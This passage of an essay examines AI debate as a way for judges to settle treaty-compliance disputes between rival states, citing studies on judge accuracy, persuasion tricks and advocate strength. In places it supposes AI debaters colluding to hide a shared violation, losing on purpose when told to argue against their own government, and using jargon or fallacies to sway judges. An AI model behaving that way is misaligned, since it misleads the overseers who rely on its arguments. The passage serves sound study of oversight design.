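| Judge | Arguments | Right before | Right after |
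|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Individual people | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The drops for the single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the other three changes probably are not. People who had read a debate still did only a little better than the 50% they would get by guessing. About half had started with a false belief about the topic, which makes the improvement more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that debate about COVID-19 claims made people more accurate than a single adviser did, even when they held strong opinions beforehand, as diplomats certainly would.

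Rhetoric can cancel much of this benefit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The effect might be smaller in an ordinary debate, because the researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, but a government preparing its case would select its tricks in the same way.

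A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse.

### When the debaters work for governments

In most experiments, researchers assign someone to argue the wrong side. Rival states don't need this, because the inspecting state already wants to find every flaw in the host's case. The two states' models would probably also miss different errors. In each pairing, Elasky and colleagues used models from the same family, and in an online discussion of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader suggested that a critic might miss the same errors as the judge.

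Opposed interests don't make either side honest, however. A host might deny a real violation while the accuser supports a true charge with a forged photograph. A judge that has to name one winner will then endorse something false, so it should rule on each claim separately and be free to reject claims from both sides.

Secret evidence is harder to handle. The United States would not show Russia the radar track of the 9M729 missile, and a judge could hardly rely on a track that Russia's model had no chance to challenge. A sealed room, like the one Cankaya proposes for data centres, could let the judge read both sides' secrets, but the judge would then have to find the flaws in each side's evidence without help from the opposing model. It would be better for each state to seal its evidence before the debate and reveal only the item on which the dispute ends up depending. Sometimes a state will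 be unable to reveal that item, and it may then lose an argument it deserved to win.

The state with the stronger model also has an advantage unrelated to the facts. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis had AI advocates argue real appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland before an AI judge. Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* reports that the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, and over 90% in some match-ups. Researchers can correct for this by making the models swap sides, but rival states can't, because a model told to argue against its own government could lose on purpose.

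A treaty could let the weaker side borrow an ally's model, and strict word limits would reduce the value of eloquence. A more reliable remedy is to narrow the disagreement to simple arithmetic, as in the ledger dispute. Once the two sides are arguing only about 5,512 + 6, a strong model can argue no better than a weak one. The stronger model would still be better at finding its opponent's mistakes, so this remedy would reduce its advantage but not eliminate it.

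The two sides might also collude. If two nuclear powers had both exceeded a limit, each could prefer a verdict that both had complied, perhaps to reassure their allies. Their models would then raise no objections, and the judge would have no dispute to decide. Models trained on similar text could produce the same result without any agreement, by overlooking the same evidence.

Refereed delegation needs only one honest party, so admitting more debaters helps. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a procedure for several parties in which the judge finds the first step on which they disagree, repeats it, and eliminates everyone who got it wrong. Each round removes at least one party, so a dispute among ten takes no more than ten rounds. If all treaty members could take part, any of them could expose a false result that the two powers had agreed on, but only if it had the same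 data, which the two powers would have every reason to withhold.

### A judge small enough to inspect

The judge in the ledger dispute could run on the Apple IIe. But only a person or a language model can follow an argument in ordinary language about fuel tanks or purchase records, and nobody can inspect a language model well enough to rule out a hidden bias.

Smaller models don't solve this. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether answers were correct. One with about 4 billion weights, still far too many to examine, was right 87.8% of the time. Combining judges hardly helped, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. The best jury of three reached 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single model.

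Sharing the judge also lets each state train its debater in private to exploit the judge's weaknesses, since a state that has inspected the judge has a copy of it. The states could instead agree on a large pool of judges and draw one at random after the debate has ended. This would make such training less useful, unless the judges in the pool had the same weaknesses.

A panel of people avoids the problem of hidden weights, and Carro and colleagues' results suggest how to run one. People did best when the researchers combined their separate votes, and discussion after the debate added almost nothing. Discussion did some harm in panels of three identical AI models, where judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). This pattern reversed in panels of different models. A treaty panel should therefore be varied and vote without trying to reach a consensus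 first. Panellists appointed by the two governments would probably vote with their governments anyway, leaving the decision to any neutral members.

Another solution is to require every debate to end in a fact that a small program or an inspector can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of two models, an author and a reviewer, arguing about a large piece of software. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value, the author traces the function's steps, and the argument narrows to which version of a library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the software.

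The dispute over the vaccine laboratory could proceed the same way. The inspecting state's model argues that the laboratory bought more growth medium than its declared output required. The host's model replies that the surplus is in storage, and the two agree that this would mean 40 unopened drums. An inspector counts them. If there are only 25, the host's explanation fails, and nobody has to trust either model's claims about biology. If all 40 are there, the host has answered one accusation but hasn't shown that the laboratory works only on vaccines.

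Some debates will never reach such a fact. Two models could argue for weeks about what a laboratory's managers intend and still disagree about how to interpret an ambiguous letter. The judge should then return no verdict and give the governments the exact claim that the models still dispute.

A language model or panel that can reach a verdict will still sometimes be wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what would have to be true before a company could rely on debate to keep an AI research agent honest, and one requirement is that the setting can tolerate some errors. A government deciding whether to leave a treaty cannot tolerate such errors. Errors matter much less when choosing which suspected site to inspect next, because a wrong verdict wastes one visit.
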